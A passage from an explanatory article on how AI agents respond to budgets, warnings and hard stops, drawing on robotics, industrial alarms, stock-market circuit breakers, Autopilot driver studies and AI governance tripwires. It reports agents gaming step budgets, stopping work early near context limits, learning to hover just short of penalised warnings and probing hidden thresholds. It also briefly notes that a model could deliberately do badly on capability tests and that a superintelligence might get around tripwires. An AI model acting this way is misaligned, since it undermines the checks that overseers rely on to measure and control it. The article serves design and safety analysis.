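| 100 | No | 12.6% | 14.2 | 1.4 | 9.9 cents |

With a limit of 10 searches, the agent used 79% of them without the tracker and 85% with it. Knowing the budget moved it slightly closer to the limit, just as the warning light in the earlier model let the agent settle nearer the stop. The agent with the tracker also did as well as an agent with no tracker and ten times the limit, at about two-thirds of the cost.

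Without the tracker, agents with a large budget mostly stopped long before using it. They concluded that they had a good enough answer or were stuck, even though their context windows weren't full. Liu and colleagues told such agents that they still had budget and should keep looking. This improved their accuracy up to a point, but agents with the tracker kept improving beyond that point.

The experiment can't separate the effect of the count from the effect of the advice that came with it. The tracker's text includes an instruction to make the best use of resources and, at the start of a run, recommendations for how to use tools at different budget levels. An agent that sees only "2 searches remaining" might behave differently. The tested models are also several generations old, and newer ones may need less prompting to use a budget well.

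### Training agents under a budget

Some models do badly with a budget even when they can see it. *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (Lamb, Golinski and colleagues, 2026) tested two small Qwen3.5 models that were told their total budget at the start of each task and the remaining amount after every turn. Most of the tasks came from AppWorld, where an agent writes code to carry out everyday jobs in simulated apps. With 36 steps allowed, the larger model succeeded within the budget 37% of the time and the smaller one 19%.

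Ordinary training improved these results, but the agents still didn't keep to the budget well. When the reward depended only on completing the task, with no penalty for going over budget, they often did so, even though they saw the same count and the same instruction to stay within the limit. Their usage also changed little when the stated budget changed.

Lamb and colleagues then compared ten ways of making the budget matter. The table shows six of them for a task with a budget of 20 steps, where completing the task earns 1 point before any penalty. The last column shows how many percentage points each method's rate of success within budget fell below the best method's rate at the same budget, averaged across two model sizes and four kinds of budget.

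| Training rule | Success in 16 steps | Success in 24 steps | Failure in 24 steps | Gap to best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut the run off at 20 steps | 1 | 0 | 0 | 7.6 |
| Let it run on, but give no points over budget | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3.3 |
| Give −1 for any run over budget | 1 | −1 | −1 | 6.0 |
| Charge for every step from the start | 0.6 | 0.4 | −0.6 | 3.8 |
| Charge only beyond the budget, on a smooth curve | 1 | 0.8 | −0.2 | 3.8 |
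| Learned charge for going over, plus a charge for the size of the excess | 1 | 0.4 to 0.9 | −0.6 to −0.1 | 2.9 |

The results in the first two rows differ even though the rules give the same scores. Agents whose runs were cut off by the harness never experienced what happened after the limit. When the harness let runs continue, training could also discourage actions taken past the limit, as long as another attempt at the same task had succeeded within the budget. Cutting runs off saved computing time, but the resulting agents succeeded within the budget less often. Their perfect record of staying within the limit during training was no evidence that they had learned to stop by themselves, because the harness enforced the limit.

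#### A heavy penalty can make agents hesitate

A penalty of −1 for any overrun generally produced the best compliance but reduced success within the budget. Lamb and colleagues suggest the penalty may make agents hesitant near the limit.

Suppose an agent has two steps left and a 40% chance of finishing its task in time, and will overrun its budget if it tries and fails. Finishing earns 1 point and giving up earns 0. If an overrun also earns 0, trying is worth 0.4 points on average, so the agent should try. If an overrun earns −1, trying is worth 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2 points, so the agent should give up while it is still within budget. Its compliance record then improves because it abandoned a task it might have completed.

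#### Early charges had no clear advantage

Penalizing from the first step is the closest of these rules to a penalized warning zone. Agents trained this way had an average gap of 3.8 points, and those trained with a smoother penalty that also began before the limit had a gap of 4.3. Neither rule did better than giving no points over budget. Lamb and colleagues conclude that early pressure to finish doesn't necessarily lead to more success within the budget.

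Small differences in this ranking may be due to chance, because most methods were trained only once per setting. One method's success rate varied by about ten percentage points across different random seeds at some budgets. The evidence that penalizing overruns helps is therefore stronger than the evidence for any particular penalty.

#### What the agents learned

The budget-trained agents learned to fit more work into each step. A step was one block of code, which could contain any number of requests to the apps. Agents trained only to complete tasks made about one request per step. Several of the budget-trained agents made about 1.9 requests per step when they had 10 steps, and 1.5 to 1.6 when they had 32.

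Whether this counts as gaming depends on what the budget is meant to limit. If the designer wants to limit the number of turns, the agents adapted as intended, and their instructions had told them to combine requests. If the designer used steps as a rough measure of the load on the apps, the agents took fewer steps without reducing that load.

The improvement carried over to budgets the agents hadn't seen in training and, for step budgets, to harder tasks and a different set of personal-assistant tasks. But no method kept every run within its budget, so Lamb and colleagues recommend keeping a hard cutoff where the limit is strict. They used two small models from one family and didn't test the prompt's advice separately from the training.

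### Why might an agent stop too early?

#### Wrong estimates

Cognition's remedy is the best evidence that a mistaken estimate of the remaining tokens contributed to context anxiety. Such an estimate can make early stopping look sensible. Suppose an agent can submit partial work now for 60 points or try to finish the task for 100, and it will earn nothing if the harness cuts it off first. Finishing will take between 20,000 and 60,000 more tokens, with every amount equally likely. If the agent has 50,000 tokens left, it has a 75% chance of finishing, so continuing would earn 75 points on average. If it wrongly believes it has only 40,000, it will estimate a 50% chance and an average of 50 points, so it will submit the partial work.

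An agent with a correct count of its remaining tokens could still wrap up early if it misunderstood what happens at the limit. If the harness will summarize the conversation and let the agent continue, running out of space does very little harm, and the agent should carry on regardless. Sonnet 4.5 wrapped up early even in Anthropic's harness with compaction, where reaching the limit wouldn't have ended the work.

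#### Habits from training

An estimate can explain when an agent starts to hurry, but not why it cuts corners instead of, for example, saving its notes and continuing. Cutting corners probably comes from training. If a model's training runs often ended at a context limit and unfinished work received no reward, training would favour submitting something before the end. The model might keep this habit in a harness where reaching the limit is harmless.

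Kellogg (2025) made a related guess in *Sonnet 4.5 is not fungible*, soon after Cognition's report. Kellogg suspected that Sonnet 4.5 tends to summarize near the limit and write notes to files because it was trained to work in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, which summarizes long conversations and can divide work among several agents.

The evidence for these explanations is indirect. The behaviour disappeared in Opus 4.5, which could be due to a change in training or to better estimates of the space left. Lamb and colleagues found that how training treats overruns can affect how often agents comply and succeed. But they didn't report how often the agents trained with a cutoff gave up with budget to spare, so their results don't test the explanations directly.

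#### Following instructions

An agent that stops when it reads "FINISH NOW" may simply be following the instruction. In Dahal and colleagues' scheme, stopping at 90% of the budget is the correct response, and the designer has chosen to give up the remaining 10% as a reserve.

Instructions explain less about context anxiety, in which Sonnet 4.5 stopped while it still had ample space. Cognition remedied this by changing the size of the window. Instructions also aren't always enough to make an agent stop. Lamb and colleagues told every agent to stay strictly within its budget, but the larger of their untrained models still exceeded its token budget in more than half of its runs.

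## Where should a warning start, and should the agent see it?

A warning should start far enough before the hard stop to give the agent time to react and slow down, with a margin for sensor errors, but not so early that it covers normal work. Showing the agent the threshold helps it stop in time, but also lets it plan to stay just short of the threshold. In one study, drivers who learned the timing of a warning avoided the penalty that followed it while being less attentive to the road. Studies of stock markets have produced conflicting results on whether a visible threshold draws prices towards it.

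### How much room the agent needs

Suppose a robot is moving at speed v towards a hard stop. During its reaction time t, it keeps its speed and covers a distance of v × t. Braking at a rate a then takes v/a seconds at an average speed of v/2, which adds v²/(2a). The robot may also misjudge its position. If its errors follow a bell curve with standard deviation s, the designer can add a margin of k standard deviations. The least distance between the warning and the stop is therefore

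d = v t + v²/(2a) + k s.

For a robot moving at 2 m/s that reacts in 0.5 seconds and brakes at 2 m/s², with s = 0.1 m and k = 4, this gives 1 + 1 + 0.4 = 2.4 m. An error exceeds the 0.4 m margin about once in 31,600 readings. The table keeps this margin and varies the other values.

| Speed | Reaction time | Braking | Least distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 m/s | 0.5 s | 2 m/s² | 1.15 m |
| 2 m/s | 0.5 s | 2 m/s² | 2.4 m |
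| 2 m/s | 1 s | 2 m/s² | 3.4 m |
| 2 m/s | 0.5 s | 1 m/s² | 3.4 m |
| 4 m/s | 0.5 s | 2 m/s² | 6.4 m |

A fixed warning line at 2.4 m comes far too late for a robot moving at 4 m/s and more than a metre too early for one moving at 1 m/s. Adjusting the line to the robot's speed avoids both problems, but the agent must be able to observe its own speed. Otherwise it will sometimes get a warning at a given position and sometimes not, for no reason it can detect.

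The hard stop also needs room, because it can't halt the robot instantly. If the automatic brake reacts in 0.1 seconds and slows the robot at 4 m/s², it must engage 0.2 + 0.5 + 0.4 = 1.1 m before a wall. The warning should then start 2.4 m before that point, or 3.5 m from the wall.

The formula gives only the minimum warning distance. The largest sensible distance depends on how close normal work brings the agent to the stop. Panchal and colleagues' humanoid did worse at everything when its warning zone began at half the limit, probably because ordinary walking fell inside the zone. If a robot's job regularly takes it within 2 m of the stop, a warning at 2.4 m will keep going off. Slowing the robot to 1.7 m/s would bring the minimum distance just below 2 m.

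For an agent with a budget, the equivalent of braking distance is the work it needs to finish properly. In Dahal and colleagues' scheme, the controlling agent reads notices only between rounds of work. If a round takes 150 calls and submitting the result takes 10, the instruction to finish has to come by call 1,040 of 1,200, not 1,080, even without a margin for error.

### Alarms and trips in industrial plants

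Chemical plants and nuclear reactors have long used separate settings for *alarms*, which prompt an operator to act, and *trips*, which shut equipment down automatically. For example, a tank's level might rise by 1 percentage point a minute, and its inlet pump might trip at 90%. If the operator needs 10 minutes to find the cause and close a valve, the alarm has to sound at 80% or lower.

ISA-18.2, the main American standard for alarms in process plants, defines an alarm partly by the timely response it requires, so a signal that requires no action shouldn't be an alarm. Operations and control engineers usually choose the alarm settings. Trip settings are set out in a separate safety specification under IEC 61511, the international standard for automatic safety systems in these plants. The trip normally has its own sensors and valves, so a fault in the ordinary controls doesn't disable it.

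US nuclear regulation sets the division of ownership by law. A reactor's licence contains *safety limits* and *limiting safety system settings*, at which automatic protection must act early enough to keep the reactor within those limits. Engineers calculate the settings by working backwards from the safety limit, allowing for delays and instrument errors, much as in the formula. The company running the reactor needs the regulator's approval to change these settings, but it can generally adjust earlier alarms under its own procedures. If the reactor exceeds a safety limit, the company must shut it down and can't restart it until the regulator agrees.

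The same division would suit a learning agent. The team that trains the agent could move the warning and adjust its penalty to improve performance, while someone else controlled the stop. If one setting controls both the warning and the stop, as the soft joint limit does for Isaac Lab's standard penalty and termination, changing it to improve training also moves the stop.

### Stock markets with a visible line

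Stock exchanges provide a large natural experiment with published limits. A *circuit breaker* suspends trading when prices move too far in a day. China introduced one with two stages on January 1, 2016. If the CSI 300, an index of 300 large Chinese companies, moved 5% from its previous close, trading paused for 15 minutes. If it moved 7%, the market closed for the day. The pause was harsher than most soft warnings because nobody could trade during it, but trading could resume afterwards.

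On January 4, the first trading day under the rule, the index fell 5% by 1:12 p.m. Trading resumed 15 minutes later, and by 1:33 the index was down 7%. On January 7 it fell 5% within 12 minutes of the opening, and it was down 7% about a minute after trading resumed. Regulators suspended the rule the next day.

Many commentators blamed the circuit breaker itself. Under the *magnet effect* hypothesis, which Subrahmanyam proposed in 1994, traders who expect a halt hurry to sell before it locks them in. Their selling pushes the price towards the threshold and makes the halt more likely.

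#### How a halt could attract prices

*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and Wang, 2017) models this process mathematically with two kinds of investor, one more optimistic than the other about a company's future dividends. Without a circuit breaker, the share price is an average of their valuations, weighted by wealth. If the optimists value a share at 100 and hold 90% of the wealth, and the pessimists value it at 90, the price is about 99.

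A halt changes this because nobody can sell once trading stops. Optimists who borrowed to buy shares would risk default if bad news arrived during the halt, so they sell shares and repay their loans before it begins. The price then has to fall to 90, the pessimists' valuation, for them to hold the remaining shares, however little of the wealth they have. Investors expect this, so the optimists start selling earlier, and prices become lower and more volatile as they approach the threshold.

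The effect is larger when the pessimists hold less of the wealth. If they held half of it in this example, the price before the halt would be 95, and it would fall only 5 points instead of 9. In the model, the circuit breaker makes almost no difference to the chance of a halt when the price is far from the threshold, but raises it more as the price gets closer. Very near the threshold the difference disappears again, because the price would almost certainly have reached that level anyway.

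A regulator who chooses a threshold from past price data will expect too few halts, because traders had no threshold to react to when the data were collected. Similarly, logs from before a designer adds a warning can show how often the agent reached a given level, but not how often it will once the warning affects its behaviour.

#### What the market data show

In the published version of the paper, Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024) report that market data support the model. The test, which Vereckey describes in *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers*, used trades in S&P 500 futures from 2013 to 2020. As the market fell towards a threshold, volatility rose at an accelerating rate, trading increased, and further sharp falls became more likely. But markets usually become more volatile during large falls even without a circuit breaker, so this pattern alone is weak evidence that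 the threshold caused it.

Jian, Zhu and colleagues, in *Intraday price jumps, market liquidity, and the magnet effect of circuit breakers*, studied second-by-second prices of Chinese index futures during the four days with the circuit breaker and during a period without it when the index moved far enough that the rule would have halted trading. Near the threshold, prices were no more likely to fall than before, and ordinary volatility stayed about the same. But sudden price jumps became more likely, and distance from the threshold predicted them only while the circuit breaker was in force. Demand for immediate trades also rose near the threshold, but supply did not rise to match it.

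Other work on the same four days reached different conclusions. *Do Circuit Breakers Impede Trading Behavior?* found no magnet effect between the 5% and 7% thresholds. Kim, Suardi and Zhao, in *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China*, found that the halts delayed the market's move to a new price and increased volatility. With only two days of halts, the findings can easily depend on what each study measured.

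The US evidence mostly points against a magnet effect. US trading pauses for 15 minutes when the S&P 500 falls 7%, pauses again at 13%, and ends for the day at 20%. The index fell 7% on four days in March 2020, and after one of those halts it fell as far as 12.18% but didn't reach 13%. On another day it fell 6.07% but didn't reach 7%, according to the *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021). The group, made up of stock exchanges, the brokers' self-regulator and advisers from trading firms, concluded that the data didn't support a magnet effect at 7% or 13%. It had too little data to draw a conclusion about 20%.

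This is thin evidence, since only one day came near each threshold without crossing it. The group also cited the continued fall in prices after the halts at 7%, but that doesn't show whether the fall had sped up before the halts. Another study of the same halts offers more direct evidence. In a 2022 summary, *New Research Finds Circuit Breakers Effective as Tools to Manage Volatility*, the World Federation of Exchanges reports that traders tended to hold back from aggressive trading just before the halts. The federation represents exchanges, which run the circuit breakers, so it has an interest in the result.

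#### Thresholds too close together

There is more agreement that two stages shouldn't be too close together. On October 27, 1997, US trading paused for 30 minutes after the Dow Jones index fell 350 points, or 4.54%. Trading resumed at 3:06 p.m., and by 3:30 the index was down 550 points, which closed the market for the day. According to the working group, many people thought the low thresholds, the small gap between them and the threat of closure may have added to the selling after the first halt. The exchanges raised the thresholds to 10%, 20% and 30% the following year.

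China's gap of 2 percentage points was even smaller than the 1997 gap of about 2.6 points. When a warning comes this close to the stop, people mainly learn from it that the stop is coming, and by then it is too late to do much except hurry.

### Drivers who learned the timing

Car makers use a graduated warning to keep drivers attentive while software steers. In *Finding windows of opportunity*, Mueller, Gershon and colleagues (2024) followed 14 people who had never used such a system as each drove a Tesla Model 3 with Autopilot for a month. The researchers work at the US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

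Autopilot first showed a message and a flashing blue light when it detected too little turning force on the steering wheel. If the driver didn't respond within about 15 seconds, it added a beep, then more beeps. Finally it sounded a continuous tone, slowed the car and locked the driver out of Autopilot for the rest of the trip. It sometimes skipped stages.

The drivers received 3,858 warnings in 12,161 miles with Autopilot on. Of these, 72 went beyond the first stage and 16 ended in a lockout. Four drivers had all the lockouts, and one of them had 12. The table shows estimated rates for the warnings and a simple count for the lockouts.

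| Week | First-stage warnings per 1,000 miles | Escalated warnings per 1,000 miles | Lockouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 262 | 4.2 | 9 |
| 2 | 284 | 2.5 | 4 |
| 3 | 328 | 2.1 | 2 |
| 4 | 331 | 1.5 | 1 |

The drivers' lockouts became much less frequent. But in the seconds around first-stage warnings, the share of time with both hands off the wheel was 33 percentage points higher in the fourth week than in the first. Drivers also looked away from the road more and spent more time on things like phones and food. After a warning ended, they took their hands off the wheel about a second sooner than in the first week.

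Mueller and colleagues conclude that the drivers had learned the sequence and found "windows of opportunity" within it. The drivers' lapses became shorter but more frequent. This is close to hovering, since drivers kept returning to the first stage of the warning while avoiding the lockout. But the researchers didn't measure attention over whole trips, so they can't say whether total inattention rose.

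The sensor also let drivers stop the warning easily without paying attention. Drivers stopped 14% of the warnings by turning a dial on the steering wheel and 3% by moving the wheel with a knee or another part of the body. The sensor produced many false alarms. In about half of the first-stage cases with usable video, the driver already had a hand on the wheel but wasn't turning it enough.

The study had no comparison group without warnings. The drivers were getting used to both the car and Autopilot, and might have become less attentive even without warnings. IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) describes a separate study of 29 drivers that supports this possibility. Two groups became more distracted over a month of driving with a Volvo system. A third group, which drove after Volvo had updated the system's attention reminders and steering,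 didn't become more distracted but was distracted more than 30% of the time throughout. The researchers couldn't tell whether the updates had caused the difference.

### What carries over to machine agents

The most relevant lesson from the drivers is that a regular warning can be used as a timer. An agent that loses reward only when a warning escalates has an incentive to learn how long it can wait, and it gets far more practice in training than the drivers got in a month. After training, an agent with fixed weights can't improve as the drivers did unless it can carry notes or memories from one run to the next.

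The drivers' motives don't apply to robots. The drivers wanted to eat, talk and look at their phones, and supervising a steering system is dull. A robot neglects a safety signal only if its reward, its training or a fault in its design leads it to. People also vary in ways that copies of one policy don't, so a single driver could produce three-quarters of the lockouts. A flaw in one policy affects every robot that runs it.

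The magnet effect needs even more caution because it depends on competition between traders, and a single robot approaching a joint limit has no competitors. The closest parallel for one agent is the hurry that engineers saw in Claude Sonnet 4.5 near its context limit.

Several agents that share one budget would be much more like traders. Suppose ten agents share 1,000 calls, with a warning at 900. An agent that pauses to think after the warning may find that the others have used the last 100 calls, so each agent has a reason to use calls quickly. That reason would disappear if each agent had its own budget of 100 calls.

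### Choosing the design

#### Visible, hidden or random lines

Hiding a fixed threshold may achieve little, because those affected can work out where it is. In *Managing Excess Volatility*, Clapham, Gomber and colleagues compared the German trading platform Xetra, which keeps secret the thresholds at which it interrupts trading in a share, with the Madrid exchange, which publishes them. Disclosure made no difference to how well the interruptions calmed prices. The researchers suggest that traders can estimate the hidden thresholds from past trades. The exchanges also differed in the length of their interruptions and the width of their thresholds, which makes the effect of secrecy hard to isolate.

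An agent in training can find a hidden line in the same way, by noticing when penalties begin. Secrecy also removes the benefit of a warning that gives the agent information. In the earlier model, a warning light that halved the noise more than halved the chance of a stop, even though the agent moved closer to the limit. But a visible warning can make probing worthwhile for an agent that doesn't know where the stop is.

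A designer can publish some details and withhold others. The Vienna Stock Exchange's *volatility interruption* page gives the range of possible thresholds for each group of shares but not the exact threshold for any one share. In a 2025 report on draft circuit-breaker rules, the EU's markets regulator, ESMA, dropped a plan to make exchanges publish yearly information on when their circuit breakers had been triggered. Exchanges would report on this to regulators instead. Some respondents had warned that too much detail could mislead the public or help people manipulate prices.

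Randomising the line prevents the agent from learning its exact position, but the agent can still learn the average. Suppose the invented agent, which earns x points per step at level x, is charged 2 points per unit above a hidden line that moves to a random position between 75 and 85 at every step. For x between 75 and 85, the average charge is (x − 75)²/10. Above 80, raising x by another unit adds more to the average charge than to the agent's earnings, so the agent settles at 80. It would also settle there if the line were visible and fixed at 80, but it would then avoid the average charge of 2.5 points per step.

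The random line also makes the agent's position more sensitive to the task's reward. If the task gave 1.5 points per unit, the agent would move up to 82.5, whereas a fixed line at 80 with the same charge would still keep it at 80. Randomising helps most where an agent could exploit exact timing. Both exchanges in Clapham and colleagues' comparison end their interruptions at a random moment within a 30-second period, so traders can't time an order for the last instant.

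Moving the hard stop at random works like extra noise. It makes the agent keep a larger margin, but it also ends some runs at levels that would have been safe.

#### One step or a slope

A single-step penalty is easy to explain and record, but it gives an agent already past the line little reason to turn back. A sloped penalty gives it a reason throughout the zone, but the designer has to match the steepness to the task's reward.

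Warnings can also escalate over time, as they do in Autopilot. Mueller and colleagues suggest that warnings could start earlier and escalate faster, and that escalation could depend on how often the driver has recently triggered them. A driver who kept waiting for the first warning before touching the wheel would then have less and less time to respond. The main drawback is false alarms. With the sensor in this study, such a system would also have counted warnings against drivers who had a hand on the wheel all along.

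#### Separate lines for entering and leaving

A warning with one threshold can flicker. If a robot stays right at a threshold 2.4 m from the stop and its distance readings vary independently with a standard deviation of 0.1 m, about half of the readings fall on each side of the threshold. With ten readings a second, the warning switches on or off about five times a second.

Control engineers prevent this by using one threshold to turn the warning on and another to turn it off. If the warning starts at 2.4 m but ends only when a reading exceeds 2.8 m, a chance reading would end it only about once an hour for a robot that stays at 2.4 m. When the warning carries a penalty, the gap also discourages an agent from staying close to 2.4 m, because after one accidental crossing it has to back off another 0.4 m to end the warning.

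That retreat takes time, and it may be unnecessary if the crossing was a sensor error. The agent also needs to know whether the warning is on. At 2.6 m, the warning could be on or off depending on what happened earlier, so an agent that sees only its distance can't predict the penalty.

#### A signal the agent can't alter

When the US exchanges chose what should trigger a market-wide halt, the working group preferred an index of 500 shares to any single tradable product, because a temporary imbalance of orders can distort one product's price. It also recommended that a separate organisation calculate the index independently as a backup.

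For an agent, the equivalent is a measurement from a sensor or program that the agent can't write to, preferably of the danger itself rather than something that usually accompanies it. Steering force was a poor measure of attention because a driver could supply it with a knee. A second measurement makes gaming harder but adds expense, and the designer has to decide what happens when the two disagree. Stopping whenever either one reaches the limit is safer, but then a false reading from either can stop the agent unnecessarily.

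#### Records and tests without the warning

The driving study shows why the log should cover the whole warning zone. If the researchers had recorded only lockouts, they would have seen just a fall from nine a week to one. They also recorded first-stage warnings and hands-off driving, so they could see that both had risen. For a robot, the most useful record is its distance from the stop, its speed, and whether the warning was on, at every step. This takes little storage space, but someone has to review it.

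Designers should also test the agent with the warning switched off and the hard stop still in place. If the agent keeps the same distance from the stop, its caution is part of its policy. If it moves closer, it relies on the signal, as some agents trained with a shield relied on the shield. Moving the signal but not the stop shows whether the agent follows the signal or its own estimate of the danger.

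These tests will cause some hard stops, so they should be run in simulation or with a wide safety margin. A designer who counts only stops can also need many runs. If switching off the warning raised the share of runs ending in a stop from 1% to 3%, it would take nearly 800 runs with the warning and as many without it to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Measuring the distance from the stop at every step would usually reveal a change much sooner.

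### Tripwires in AI governance

*Tripwire* has two meanings in writing about AI risk, and only one refers to a limit on the agent itself. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom used it for a mechanism that runs diagnostic tests on an AI system, possibly without the system's knowledge, and shuts it down if it finds signs of dangerous activity. This is a hard stop whose threshold may be hidden from the agent. Bostrom thought tripwires would be most useful during a system's development, and doubted that they could contain a superintelligent system, which might find ways around them.

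*A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024) uses "tripwire" for an AI ability that should trigger action by the developer. Tripwires are part of if-then commitments, in which a company promises to have certain protections in place if a model gains a certain ability, and to delay the model's development or release if necessary. Examples include the ability to guide a non-expert through making and releasing a chemical or biological weapon that could cause a catastrophe, and the ability to automate AI research or greatly speed it up.

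Karnofsky looked for abilities that might arrive fairly soon and could do very large damage, for example by creating a substantial chance of a catastrophe costing more than $10 billion. The protections against them also had to be difficult to put in place, because a company that can remove a risk quickly and cheaply can do so without waiting for a tripwire.

Karnofsky calls the hardest practical test of such an ability a *limit eval*. For the weapons example, a model might have to guide an amateur through an equally difficult but harmless task. Because this is slow and expensive, developers can first use easier tests that any model able to pass the limit eval should also pass. Failing an easier test is good evidence that the model is well short of the tripwire. Passing one works like a warning, since the developer then needs harder tests and may need to prepare protections.

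By December 2024, when Karnofsky was writing, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had published fairly detailed frameworks of this kind, and 16 companies had said they would produce one. Karnofsky noted that the companies had explained little about how they chose their thresholds, and that vague wording left a lot of room for interpretation. Developers have since revised their frameworks. Google DeepMind's 2025 version includes early-warning tests with an alert threshold, intended to flag a model that might reach a critical level before the next round of testing. The reasoning is the same as for reaction distance, because the gap between the alert threshold and the critical level has to cover whatever progress the model could make between tests.

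These thresholds bind developers, not agents. Crossing one doesn't interrupt a model mid-task or reduce its reward, and the model may have no information about where the threshold lies. The developer therefore has most of the incentive to hover by releasing a model just below a threshold, or to game the measurement by choosing tests that are unlikely to detect the ability. A model could affect the result by deliberately doing badly on a test, but the developer would still have the duty to respond.
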